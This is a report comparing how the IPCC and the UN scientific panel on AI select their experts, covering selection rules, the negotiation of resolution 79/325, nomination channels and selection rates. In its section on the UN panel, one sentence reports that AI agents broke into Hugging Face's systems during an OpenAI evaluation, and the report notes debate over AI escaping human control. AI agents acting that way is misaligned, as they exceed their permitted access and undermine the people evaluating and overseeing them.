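# How experts are chosen for IPCC reports and the UN scientific panel on AI

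## What the two bodies do and whom they need

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) are international bodies that assess research for governments. Their experts review published research rather than carry out new studies, judge how well the evidence supports each finding, and write reports meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The IPCC has done this for climate change since 1988; the UN AI Panel began work in 2026. The reports depend on the judgement of the people who write them, so both bodies need a way to choose those people. Both want experts who are outstanding in their fields and who together represent many parts of the world. How much these two aims conflict depends partly on how many posts there are and what the people in them have to do.

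### The IPCC

The IPCC is a panel of 195 governments, and the scientists who write its reports are not members. Government delegates meet at least once a year in a plenary session, where they make decisions by consensus. According to the IPCC, the plenary decides the budget, the outline of each report and the rules of procedure. It also elects the IPCC Bureau, the 34 scientists who lead the organisation for one assessment cycle. Between sessions, each government deals with the IPCC through a focal point, the national office that sends nominations and comments.

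The IPCC has three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how societies adapt, and Working Group III the ways of limiting it. Each produces one volume of an assessment report, and a Synthesis Report then draws the volumes together. The co-chairs and vice-chairs of each working group form its Working Group Bureau, which picks the group's authors and oversees scientific quality under the IPCC's *Terms of Reference of the Bureau*.

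Four roles make up a chapter team:

| Role | Number | Work | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating lead author | Usually two per chapter, one from a developed and one from a developing country | Runs the chapter and shares responsibility for its content | Working Group Bureau |
| Lead author | A team for each chapter | Writes the sections in their own field, mainly by synthesising published work | Working Group Bureau |
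| Review editor | At least two per chapter | Checks that the authors deal with review comments | Working Group Bureau |
| Contributing author | As many as the chapter needs | Supplies text, data or graphs on a particular point | The chapter's coordinating lead authors and lead authors |

The IPCC does not pay its Bureau members, and the IPCC (2024) describes its authors as volunteers too. Many of them receive no direct financial support for the work, according to *The IPCC*, a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group. The guide adds that a government that nominates a scientist does not necessarily endorse the scientist's views or expect the scientist to repeat its own. The IPCC therefore needs people who know a literature well and can give years of part-time work.

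Invited experts first draft a report's outline, and the plenary agrees to it. The authors then write a first draft for expert review and a second draft for review by experts and governments together. Reviewing is the most open part of the process. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* page explains that expert reviewers put themselves forward, and that the IPCC also invites nominees who were not chosen as authors.

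Government delegates go through each IPCC volume's summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on the text. Authors take part in the session to make sure that every change is consistent with the underlying chapters. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on this stage, calls these summaries the IPCC's most circulated products, whose sentences end up in ministers' speeches and press coverage. By contrast, governments endorse the full chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating the wording, a step the IPCC (2024) calls "acceptance". Under the IPCC's procedures, as last amended (IPCC, 2013), the lead authors remain responsible for the chapters' content.

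This process is slow. The IPCC (2025) puts the interval between assessments at five to seven years, and Tony Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) puts the cycle at six to seven. The current cycle, which will produce the seventh assessment report (AR7), opened in July 2023 and should close in late 2029, but governments have not agreed when the three volumes should appear. They disagree over whether all three must be ready for the second global stocktake, which reviews progress under the Paris Agreement and ends in 2028. Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026) lists the four options delegates had in October 2026. In all four, the first volume would come out in April or May 2028 and the last between September 2028 and July 2029. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments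 agreed a budget for 2027 in early December and put off the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. The authors who accepted their posts in August 2025 are volunteers, and their work still has no fixed end date.

### The UN AI Panel

The AI panel grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution is four pages long, and much of it concerns a separate annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

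The UN panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, which means they are responsible for their own judgement and take no instructions from a government or employer. They must give the General Assembly one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may add thematic briefs when they think a subject needs one. The Assembly limited the panel's work to the non-military domain, so its reports cannot draw on a member's knowledge of autonomous weapons, for example.

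The members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. UN officials provide a secretariat. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, these officials do not direct the scientific work, and the findings need no UN review or approval. Up to twice a year the co-chairs report to the General Assembly and hear governments' views, but there is no line-by-line session like the IPCC's.

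Selection therefore matters more to governments for the UN AI Panel than for the IPCC, because they have far fewer ways to influence the panel once its members take their seats. A government that dislikes the balance of an IPCC author team can still comment on the second draft and the summary, then argue over each sentence of the summary. Governments do have one major way to influence the UN panel later, since the Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference during a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, in 2027. Leila Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, dates the members' term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, so the review could change the panel's mandate while the first members are still serving.

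Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Oweke also points out that the IPCC plenary wrote detailed rules on how to prepare reports, take decisions and handle conflicts of interest, but governments could not agree on a comparable set for the UN AI Panel. The panel therefore had to work out its own procedures while writing its first report.

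The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months into its members' term. Its first thematic brief followed on 21 September, about AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, dates the incident to that summer. The first volume of the IPCC's AR7 will appear at least two and a half years after its authors were selected. Oweke sees a drawback in the panel's faster pace, because the long IPCC cycle leaves room for extensive review and the thematic briefs get less scrutiny than the annual report. With less outside review to catch their mistakes, the panel's members need sounder judgement, and more of them need to be able to follow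 research that changes from month to month.

### Hundreds of posts and forty seats

For AR7 the IPCC appointed 664 coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors, more than sixteen times the UN AI Panel's 40 members. The kind of post matters at least as much as the number of people.

Each IPCC post is for a specific chapter. For a chapter on ice sheets, the Working Group Bureau looks for people who know the research on ice sheets, and an expert on carbon taxes would be a candidate for a different chapter. The Bureau can also seek balance across the whole report. A chapter team with nobody from South America is a weakness, but other chapters can partly make up for it. If a team turns out to lack some narrow skill, the lead authors can bring in a contributing author.

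The 40 members of the UN AI Panel are not assigned to chapters, and together they must cover everything from how AI systems work to how they affect jobs, elections and children. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* sorts its findings into seven domains, and the UN divides its member states into five regions. One specialist in each domain from each region would fill 35 of the 40 seats, before considering gender or whether to include two specialists who disagree. Many experts can cover several domains, but the calculation still gives a fair idea of how limited the space is. Each appointment changes the balance of fields, regions and genders at once, and strengthening the panel in one area weakens it in another.

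The IPCC body closest in size to the UN AI Panel is the 34-member IPCC Bureau, which also has to cover its whole subject with a geographically balanced group. But the Bureau mainly guides the work and leaves the chapters to hundreds of others. The UN AI Panel's members have to lead the assessment and also answer for its content. They can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, which should ease the problem. How much it helps will depend on how the panel uses these powers, because the resolution contains almost no detail about them.

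*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford during the negotiations, suggested an advisory council of 40 member states beside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, with four working groups below them. Governments would have had their own body, much as they do in the IPCC plenary, and the expert committee could have been smaller and more specialised. The General Assembly instead put a single group of 40 in charge and asked for geographical balance within it.

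### Expertise and representation

The expertise these bodies need has three parts. Depth means knowing a particular literature well enough to tell a solid result from a fragile one. Breadth depends more on the group than on any one member, and means that the members together know every part of the subject. The group also needs a range of views, because where competent scientists disagree, a team drawn entirely from one side may report a live dispute as settled without noticing. Under IPCC procedures, lead authors are meant to identify differing views that have significant scientific support, which is easier when the team includes some people who hold them.

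All three are clearly desirable, but they conflict even before geography is considered. A committee of the world's ten best specialists on one technique would have depth but very little else.

Representation means including people of different genders, from different regions, and from countries at different levels of development. Neither members of the UN AI Panel nor IPCC lead authors speak for their governments.

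There are two different reasons for wanting representation, and the first concerns the content of the reports. The IPCC argues that a balanced team keeps a report from leaning towards one region's perspective or overlooking questions that matter to particular groups. On this view, representation is partly a way to get expertise. The IPCC's procedures call for experts from the region on chapters about that region, presumably because they are more likely to know the local data and conditions. The argument is strongest where the subject varies from place to place, and weaker for, say, the mathematics of a climate model.

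The other reason is about whether governments will use the result. Oweke distinguishes scientific credibility, which comes from rigour and independence, from political legitimacy, which governments grant to institutions they see as responsive to their priorities and representative of diverse national contexts. A report could be scientifically credible but lack political legitimacy, and most governments could then leave it unread. This reason would hold even if a more balanced team wrote exactly the same report.

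The IPCC balances its author teams by where the authors come from, even though giving every government a seat in the plenary might seem enough for legitimacy. This suggests that its member governments and Bureau value balance partly for its effect on the reports' content. The UN AI Panel has no plenary of governments above it, so its 40 members alone have to provide both the legitimacy and the range of knowledge the content needs.

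Discipline is part of expertise, because an economist and a computer scientist know different things, and a panel without economists will be weak on economics wherever its members were born. Yet selectors balance disciplines much as they balance regions, by counting how many people they have from each field and looking for someone to fill the gap. Giving a seat to a philosopher for the sake of breadth leaves one fewer for machine-learning researchers, just as reserving a seat for one region leaves one fewer for the others. Some departures from a ranking by individual distinction therefore come from the need to cover the subject rather than from representation.

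At the IPCC, governments do much of this balancing in advance, when they agree the outline. They agreed the AR7 outlines in February 2025, six months before the author teams were complete, and their choice of chapters largely determined which fields the Working Group Bureaus had to recruit from. The UN AI Panel's selectors had no such plan. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page gives short biographies of the 40 members, and only one mentions a background in economics, that of Leslie Teo of Singapore, a former chief economist of the investment fund GIC who now leads work on language models. None mentions agriculture, although the preliminary report covers it. Short biographies are a crude measure of what people know, but with 40 seats, a whole field can easily be represented by one person.

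## Writing the selection rules

The IPCC's rules for choosing authors take up about half a page, in section 4.3.2 of Appendix A to its governing principles. The General Assembly's rules for choosing the UN AI Panel are one long sentence, paragraph 3 of resolution 79/325. Governments agreed on both texts, and both are meant to produce a mixture of expertise and balance. They differ mostly in how much discretion they leave the selectors. Nearly all of the IPCC's rules are aims for a Working Group Bureau to try to meet, while the General Assembly also set limits that its selector may not exceed.

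### The IPCC's four aims

Under section 4.3.2, the Working Group Bureau selects authors from lists that governments and observer organisations supply, and it may add other experts it knows through their publications. The IPCC wants the coordinating lead authors and lead authors, as a group, to meet four aims.

IPCC author teams should reflect the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise. Views count separately from expertise because two economists with the same training can disagree about what it costs to cut emissions. The selection rule sets no threshold of significant support, unlike the rule on reporting differing views in the text, so the Bureau has to judge whether a dissenter's position is serious enough to give them a place on the team.

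Geographical representation is the only aim with a numerical minimum. The Bureau should ensure appropriate representation of developed countries, developing countries and "economies in transition", the UN's term for formerly communist countries that moved towards markets. At least one expert, and normally two or more, should come from a developing country. The rule covers "a chapter, a report or its summary", and it is unclear which of these the number applies to. It only makes sense for a chapter, since requiring one developing-country author among the hundreds who write a report would hardly constrain the selection.

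The required number of developing-country authors is low even for a single chapter. Chapters usually pair a coordinating lead author from a developed country with one from a developing country, which is enough to meet the minimum of one. Two authors from China or Brazil would satisfy the "normally two", because the rule does not distinguish large emerging economies from the poorest countries.

The other two aims are gender balance and a mixture of people with and without previous IPCC experience. Neither has a numerical target. The procedures give no reason for wanting newcomers, but one possibility is that veterans know how to get a chapter through several rounds of review, so without deliberate effort the same people might write every report.

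The IPCC prefers local experts for regional chapters, but it should also bring in outsiders who can make an essential contribution. Under a separate rule, each chapter should normally have two to four review editors, drawn from all three groups of countries and balanced in their scientific views. That rule does not include gender or previous experience.

A Bureau that tries to meet the four aims but fails has not broken the rules. But it must then tell the plenary how it made its selection and how far it achieved the aims, so it would have to explain any large shortfall to the governments that elected it.

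### The review of 2010

The IPCC adopted its procedures in 1999, and the published text lists seven amendments, the latest in October 2013. Two came in 2011, after the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's processes in 2010. According to the IPCC (2011), two of the council's recommendations concerned selection. One covered the criteria and processes for selecting authors, and the other covered openness about how the IPCC chooses participants for scoping meetings, where invited experts draft a report's outline. Without clear criteria, a government has no standard for judging the Bureau's decision to reject its nominee.

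In October 2010, the plenary set up a task group open to every member government. It adopted revised procedures over two sessions in 2011. The four aims now serve as the kind of criteria the council asked for, and the Bureau reports to the plenary on how it applied them. For scoping meetings, selectors should weigh the same four aims and also consider whether experts have a background in stakeholder and user groups, including governments.

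At the second of the 2011 sessions, in Kampala, governments extended the four aims to the IPCC's workshops and expert meetings but weakened the geographical one. For these events, it applies only "as appropriate", and there is no minimum for developing countries. An expert meeting brings together a limited number of specialists on a single topic, so a fixed minimum could easily displace someone the meeting needs. Governments seem to have accepted that the case for representation is weaker when the task is narrower.

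They did not rank the aims, however. Suppose a Working Group Bureau has one place left on a chapter team and must choose between a man from Kenya who has never worked on an IPCC report and an experienced woman from Norway. Each would serve some of the aims better than the other, and the procedures contain no guidance on whom to choose.

### What the General Assembly asked for

In paragraph 1 of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly described the UN AI Panel as multidisciplinary, with "balanced geographic representation". In paragraph 3, it asked the Secretary-General to publish an open call based on criteria, then recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint.

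The rules for choosing those 40 people vary in strictness. The Secretary-General must choose on the basis of outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. The Secretary-General must also take into account candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to member states' nominees. The absolute conditions are that no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and that none may be employed by the UN system.

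The AI panel's requirement of outstanding expertise applies to each member, whereas the IPCC's four aims all describe the team as a whole. An IPCC Bureau can therefore choose a solid specialist because a chapter needs that speciality. For the AI panel, the Secretary-General had to find people who were each outstanding and who together formed a balanced group.

The resolution also has no equivalent of the IPCC's aim to include a range of views, though the Secretary-General was free to look for one. AI researchers disagree, for example, about how likely advanced systems are to escape human control, and 40 people from one side of that dispute could have met every condition in paragraph 3.

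However, the phrase about technological development covers a difference that the IPCC's categories leave out. China counts as a developing country in UN negotiations but is one of the world's leading countries in AI. A selector who considered only whether countries were developed or developing could overlook the many with almost no AI industry.

### The dispute over government nominations

Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to the UN, led the negotiations on the resolution from January 2025. The sharpest disagreement over selection was about the role of governments.

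The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries that Oweke represented, wanted a panel similar to the IPCC. In a statement that Iraq delivered for the bloc and China in February, the Group of 77 (2025) proposed a plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by member states. Independent scientists would do the work and go through a nomination and review process like the IPCC's. In March, the Group of 77 argued that the panel needed both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. This, it said, called for several tiers, with separate roles for governments and experts and equitable geographical representation at every level.

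Richer countries put the panel's independence first. According to Oweke, they "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence", while developing countries sought only a "tenuous" link between governments and the panel, along with more involvement in nominating experts. Oweke took part on the developing countries' side, and "tenuous" understates their demand for a plenary and an elected bureau, though they may have lowered their demands as the talks went on. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* supports Oweke's account of the richer countries, reporting that the European Union's representative told the Assembly in August that the EU had consistently given priority to the panel's scientific independence.

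Both sides had reasonable fears. If governments have no part in choosing the experts, many may not regard the report as theirs. An open competition might also favour applicants from famous universities and companies, most of which are in rich countries, while a government is more likely to know who does good work in its own country. But if governments nominate experts, some will choose people they trust not to embarrass them, and readers may then doubt even sound findings.

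The IPCC's experience is some evidence that government nominations need not do much harm. Governments have long supplied most of the names, but a Bureau of scientists makes the choice and can go outside the lists. The IPCC's experience with a plenary is less encouraging. Oweke writes that its approval procedures have become increasingly difficult as climate change has become more politicised. These difficulties arise at the end of the process, when delegates argue over the text, and have little to do with who nominated the authors. Developing countries therefore had a better case for nominations than for a plenary, and they got the nominations but not the plenary.

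### From the first paper to the final text

The starting point in February was the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized the results of the first consultations. It outlined an open nomination process under a selection committee. Panel members would be chosen for scientific merit, impartiality and expertise, with geographical balance and gender, cultural and linguistic diversity. The Group of 77 "strongly" rejected the committee, arguing that it would be unnecessary if states elected the bureau and scientists were selected on published criteria.

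The zero draft, the first full text of the resolution, followed on 19 March and divided the panel into two committees. ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce's response, reproduces the draft's clauses. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, after inviting nominations from member states, other interested parties and an international network of AI experts. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats split equally among the UN's regional groups. Members of both would serve in their personal capacity, but the Expert Committee would oversee all the panel's reports, while the Advisory Committee would only contribute to them.

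Governments went through this draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Revision 1, on 15 May, dropped the two committees and proposed a single panel of 40, whose members would be chosen by an Independent Appointment Committee of 20. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary from a civil society project on digital policy, explains that member states would nominate ten of the committee's members, whom a new government body called the Plenary on AI would elect. The Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. No draft divided the panel's own 40 seats between state nominees and the Secretary-General's choices.

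Revision 2, which appeared less than three weeks later, dropped the committee and the plenary. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations that they had based it on governments' edits and their own "bridging proposals". Under the new method, the Secretary-General would draw up a list of 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly would appoint them. Later versions kept this method but changed the conditions on the list.

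| Condition | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revision 3 (24 June) | Revision 4 (17 July) | Final text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due consideration for state nominees | Yes, and for other nominees | Yes, and for other nominees | No | Yes, with no mention of other nominees |
| At most two members per nationality | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| At most two members per affiliation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
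| No UN employees | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Varying levels of technological development | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Revision 2 drew complaints from opposite directions. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), from the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD), praised the appointment committee that the draft had removed and called the new text more "state-centric". It also reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support the text because they wanted a stronger role for member states and more help for developing countries. GPD's warning about a purely state-led selection was exaggerated, because anyone could apply and the Secretary-General would draw up the list. But the draft did remove the only body in which people outside government might have shared the decision.

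The third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* kept the clause on state nominees and added the nationality cap. Less than a month later, the fourth revision dropped both and capped affiliation instead. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández presented it as the final draft and put it under a silence procedure, meaning it would go forward unless a government objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The draft did not go through in that form, and a fifth revision followed on 1 August. The resolution that the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August included the caps on nationality and affiliation and the clause on state nominees.

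The final text restored the clause on nominees, but it promises due consideration only to nominations from member states. Revisions 2 and 3 had promised it to nominations from member states "and other nominations", which put a government's candidate and a university's on the same footing. Other people could still apply through the open call, but the new wording gave governments a little more than revision 3 had offered them. When the Group of 77 joined the consensus, it listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among the things it had pressed for.

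### Experts from industry

Drafters also had to decide what to do about experts who work for AI companies. The Oxford plan, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), would have kept them off the main expert committee. It proposed a council of member states and a smaller committee of experts. Anyone could be nominated, the Secretary-General's technology office would assemble a slate, and the council would approve it. People with current direct ties to industry or government, or with significant indirect ties such as well-paid consulting, could not apply, but former employees could.

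The proposal's two bodies, a council and an expert committee, let it deal with representation and expertise separately. Each region would get three or four council seats and the rest would be open to all, with an understanding that the leading AI countries would always have a seat. Some posts on the expert committee would be reserved for particular subjects, such as AI risk or the effects of AI on society, so the selectors would know in advance which fields they had to cover. IPCC authors are similarly assigned to chapters.

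The ban on ties would have excluded some people with relevant expertise. The ICC argued that much of the expertise on AI lies in the private sector and that a multidisciplinary panel should therefore include people from companies. This argument has merit, because a few companies build the most capable models and outsiders often cannot study them closely. Morse and colleagues partly accepted it by allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group and proposing an industry advisory council. Their bar on government employees, read strictly, could also rule out much of the field in a country where most researchers work for state universities or institutes, and the proposal does not explain how to treat such people.

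The General Assembly did not bar company employees from the panel or reserve seats for them. It required every candidate to disclose conflicts of interest and allowed at most two members from each affiliation. That limit keeps any single company from dominating the panel, but twenty companies with two employees each could fill all 40 seats without breaking it.

### Aims, floors and caps

The two bodies use three kinds of selection rules. An aim describes a quality the group should have, a floor sets a minimum number of members of a certain kind, and a cap sets a maximum.

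Aims leave selectors the most freedom. For instance, they can accept a weaker gender balance in one chapter to get a rare specialist, and make up for it elsewhere. But it is hard to show that a selector has neglected an aim, so the IPCC's requirement to report back matters. By contrast, resolution 79/325 does not require the Secretary-General to explain how the recommended list meets the criteria.

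A floor guarantees that a group is represented, but it lowers the panel's expertise when the group has too few qualified candidates. The IPCC softens its floor by keeping it low and wording it with "should" and "normally". The European Union's rules for its own scientific panel on AI, published on EUR-Lex, call for at least one expert from each member state and each associated country of the European Economic Area, but only if someone from that country applies and meets the criteria. They also cap each country at three experts.

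The UN could not have copied this, because it has 193 member states and the panel has 40 seats. It could have set a minimum number of seats for each region, as the zero draft did for the Advisory Committee. Equal shares would have given each of the five regional groups eight seats, so the African group, with 54 countries, would have had as many as the Eastern European group, with 23. Fixed shares also act as caps, so a region with eight seats and nine outstanding candidates would have had to leave one out. The final text calls for balance among regions and leaves the numbers to the Secretary-General.

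Caps are the easiest rules to check, because all it takes is a list of members and their nationalities. With at most two members per nationality, the 40 seats must go to people of at least 20 nationalities. But a panel drawn entirely from rich countries would still comply with the cap, and the only rule against such a panel is the softer language on geographical balance and technological development.

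The nationality cap mainly affects countries with many leading researchers. The Secretary-General can recommend no more than two Americans, however distinguished a third candidate may be. The IPCC has no such cap. If it had applied the same proportion to the 664 people it appointed for AR7, each country could have had up to 33, leaving far more room for its specialists in different fields.

The loss is smaller than it first appears, because the nationality cap is based on citizenship, not on the country where someone works. A Kenyan and an Indian who both teach at Stanford would use up Stanford's two places but leave both American places free. This also makes the cap a weaker guarantee of local knowledge, since a panel could include 20 or more nationalities while most of its members lived in a few rich countries. The resolution does not specify how to count someone with two passports, or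 whether a professor who also works for a company has one affiliation or two.

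## Finding candidates: government nomination and open call

A scientist who wanted to write for AR7 normally needed a nomination from a government, an observer organisation or a member of the IPCC Bureau, while anyone who wanted a seat on the UN AI Panel could apply directly with an online form and a CV. Both searches took place in 2025, lasted between five and six weeks and brought in thousands of names. The two searches missed different people, and a government could hinder either search.

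### From the IPCC's letter to the Bureau

The search for AR7 authors began on 7 March, when the IPCC (2025) wrote to every focal point, or to the foreign ministry of any country without one. It also invited observer organisations and Bureau members to nominate people. They all had until midnight on 17 April to submit nominations online.

Nominators had to name the chapters and roles that suited each candidate and attach a list of publications and a CV of up to four pages, in English. According to a guide for candidates from the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies and an IPCC observer organisation, people could apply to more than one working group, using a separate form for each, and could list up to five chapters on each form. Candidates who applied to run a chapter but were not chosen would still be considered as lead authors.

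The IPCC's letter described the authors' task as demanding, with four meetings over two or three years and all work done in English. The IPCC also expected governments and observer organisations to pay their own nominees' travel and living costs, because its trust fund helps only authors from developing countries and economies in transition. This expense may lead a small organisation to nominate fewer people than it could.

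The UK government published its national call, *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025), on 11 March. Applicants had to fill in the form for the relevant working group and email it with a CV by 10 April, a week before the IPCC's own deadline. The UK's focal point, in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, then reviewed the applications. It nominates everyone who meets the selection criteria, according to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC*.

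The British guidance mentions no limit on the number of nominees, so the screening seems closer to an eligibility check than a competition. It is less clear what the focal point checks, but presumably it looks mainly at expertise. The call lists the criteria the IPCC will use, and some of them, such as geographical representation and gender balance, can only be judged across a group of experts.

Other governments may screen differently, because the IPCC leaves this stage almost entirely to them. The criteria that followed the InterAcademy Council's review apply only to the Working Group Bureaus. Governments only have to identify "appropriate experts" for each part of the report. IPCC rules do not require a focal point to nominate people of different genders or from different institutions or parts of the country.

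The focal point entered the hydrologist's nomination, which then went to the Bureau of the relevant working group. Working Group III's Bureau received a compiled list on 21 April, just four days after the deadline, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025).

The hydrologist could also have gone through an observer organisation, or through both channels at once. A candidate with two possible nominators is much less likely to miss out because one official is indifferent. The InterAcademy Partnership recommended going through the focal point, but advised candidates who heard nothing back to try an observer organisation as well. It offered to help people from countries with no focal point, and encouraged researchers from the Global South who live in Europe to contact the focal points of both their country of origin and their country of residence.

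Observer organisations can also nominate people whom a science ministry might overlook. ICLEI, a network of more than 2,500 local and regional governments, nominated experts from its membership for the IPCC's special report on climate change and cities. The author team includes urban practitioners as well as scientists, according to ICLEI's *City experts and practitioners selected to co-author IPCC Special Report* (2025).

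### Experts the Bureau already knows

During the call, Bureau members can enter nominations in the same online system as governments. When they choose authors, they can also select people who are not on the lists, but the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013) limit this to experts "known through their publications and works".

This third route helps fill gaps in the lists. For example, a chapter may need someone who studies permafrost in Central Asia when no government has nominated such a person. A government also cannot keep a prominent scientist out of a report simply by refusing to nominate them.

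But this route only helps people whose work the Bureau already knows. The Bureau may well notice a climatologist with many papers in international journals, but probably not an engineer who has spent twenty years protecting a city from floods and has published little. A person chosen this way may also have no nominator to pay for their travel.

The IPCC seems to rarely use the route. According to its announcement of the AR7 authors, governments and observer organisations nominated all 664 of them. That may be a simplification, since Bureau members could also nominate people, and the working groups' reports on the selection don't give the number of authors from outside the lists. Still, with 3,771 nominations to choose from, the Bureaus probably had little need to look elsewhere.

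### The UN's open call

The UN accepted applications for its AI panel from 25 September 2025 until 11:59 p.m. New York time on 31 October. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) required applicants for the unpaid post to complete an online form and email a CV of up to three pages. Applications had to be in English, although the UN has six official languages.

The call listed three broad fields: AI itself, from machine learning methods to safety and security; applied AI, in areas such as medicine, agriculture and transport; and "related fields", including ethics, international law and the effects of AI on the economy. None of these fields had reserved seats, so a specialist in labour markets competed for the same seats as a specialist in computer vision.

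Under Resolution 79/325, government nominations would receive "due consideration", but the call made anyone who did not submit both the form and the CV ineligible, so a government's nominee had to apply like everyone else. The nomination was an endorsement on top of the application, and the call did not specify how much weight it would carry.

Because of the same condition, the UN had no equivalent of the IPCC's third route. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI confirms that all 40 members came from the applicants. UN officials could encourage a leading researcher to apply in October, but if they noticed in December that the pool had too few experts on, say, AI in schools, they could not invite one. This matters because the people best qualified for an unpaid post are often the busiest, and some will not apply unless someone asks them to.

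The IPCC also invites the candidates it turns down to review the drafts, and it planned to search the whole AR7 pool for participants in later expert meetings. The UN's call made no such offer. More than 2,500 people who had described their AI expertise to the UN were left with no further role, even though the panel may consult outside experts.

### What the selection rates measure

The IPCC chose about 18% of its nominees for AR7, and the UN chose about 1.5% of the applicants for its AI Panel. As the other figures in the table show, this difference does not establish that the UN panel is more than ten times as selective or that its members are more distinguished.

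| Selection | Nominations or applications | Chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR7, all three working groups | 3,771 | 664 | 17.6% |
| AR7, Working Group I | 1,019 | 193 | 18.9% |
| AR7, Working Group II | 1,541 | 249 | 16.2% |
| AR7, Working Group III | 1,211 | 222 | 18.3% |
| AR6, Working Group I | 911 | 230 | 25.2% |
| AR6, Working Group II | 1,037 | 261 | 25.2% |
| IPCC cities report, authors and review editors | 1,201 | 97 | 8.1% |
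| IPCC cities report, chapter scientists | More than 1,320 | 6 | Under 0.5% |
| UN AI Panel | More than 2,600 | 40 | About 1.5% |

The IPCC's total of 3,771 nominations counts some people more than once. It is the sum of the nominations to the three working groups, and the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025) notes that many experts were nominated to more than one group. There were therefore fewer than 3,771 candidates, and their average chance of a place was somewhat better than 18%.

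The two bodies also count candidates at different stages. The IPCC counts nominees after a focal point or an observer organisation has usually reviewed and forwarded their applications. Nobody publishes a worldwide figure for the applications that are not forwarded. The UN counted everyone who applied, including people with no realistic chance. Another thousand unqualified applicants would have lowered the UN's selection rate to about 1.1% without changing which 40 members were chosen.

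Selection rates also depend on how many posts there are and how many people hear about them. For its cities report, the IPCC chose 97 experts from 1,201 nominations, less than half the rate for AR7, under the same rules. In Working Group I, the rate fell from 25% in AR6 to 19% in AR7, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025). This happened because nominations rose by 12% while posts fell by 16%, so it is not evidence that the AR6 authors were weaker.

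Chapter scientists, the early-career researchers who support a chapter team, hold the most junior post but had the lowest success rate. The cities report had six of these places for people from developing countries, and an online call attracted more than 1,320 applications. The success rate was about a third of the UN AI Panel's, but that doesn't mean the six were more eminent than the panel's members. Both selections used an open call, which makes applying easy, and had very few places.

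A large pool can help selectors combine expertise with balance, because they are more likely to find, for instance, a woman from West Africa who is an authority on AI and health. How much it helps depends on who is in the pool, and a thousand extra applications from computer scientists in rich countries would have helped very little.

### When a government stops nominating

Until 2025, the US State Department nominated American scientists for IPCC reports and usually paid for them to attend meetings. It nominated nobody for the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7). In February 2025, the Trump administration kept the US delegation away from the plenary in Hangzhou that agreed the report's outlines. The State Department then cancelled the official nomination process, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

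American universities used the observer route instead. Ten academic institutions, including Princeton, Yale and Rutgers, already had observer status, and Rutgers describes them as the only ones in the country that could nominate experts. In March they formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society. AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025) announced an online portal on 20 March where US researchers could put themselves forward. The portal stayed open until 4 April.

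The alliance submitted more than 280 nominations (AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* gives both 284 and 282). Several dozen US researchers won places in AR7 despite the government's refusal. The alliance was more open than the usual system in one respect, because researchers at any US institution could apply without going through a federal official.

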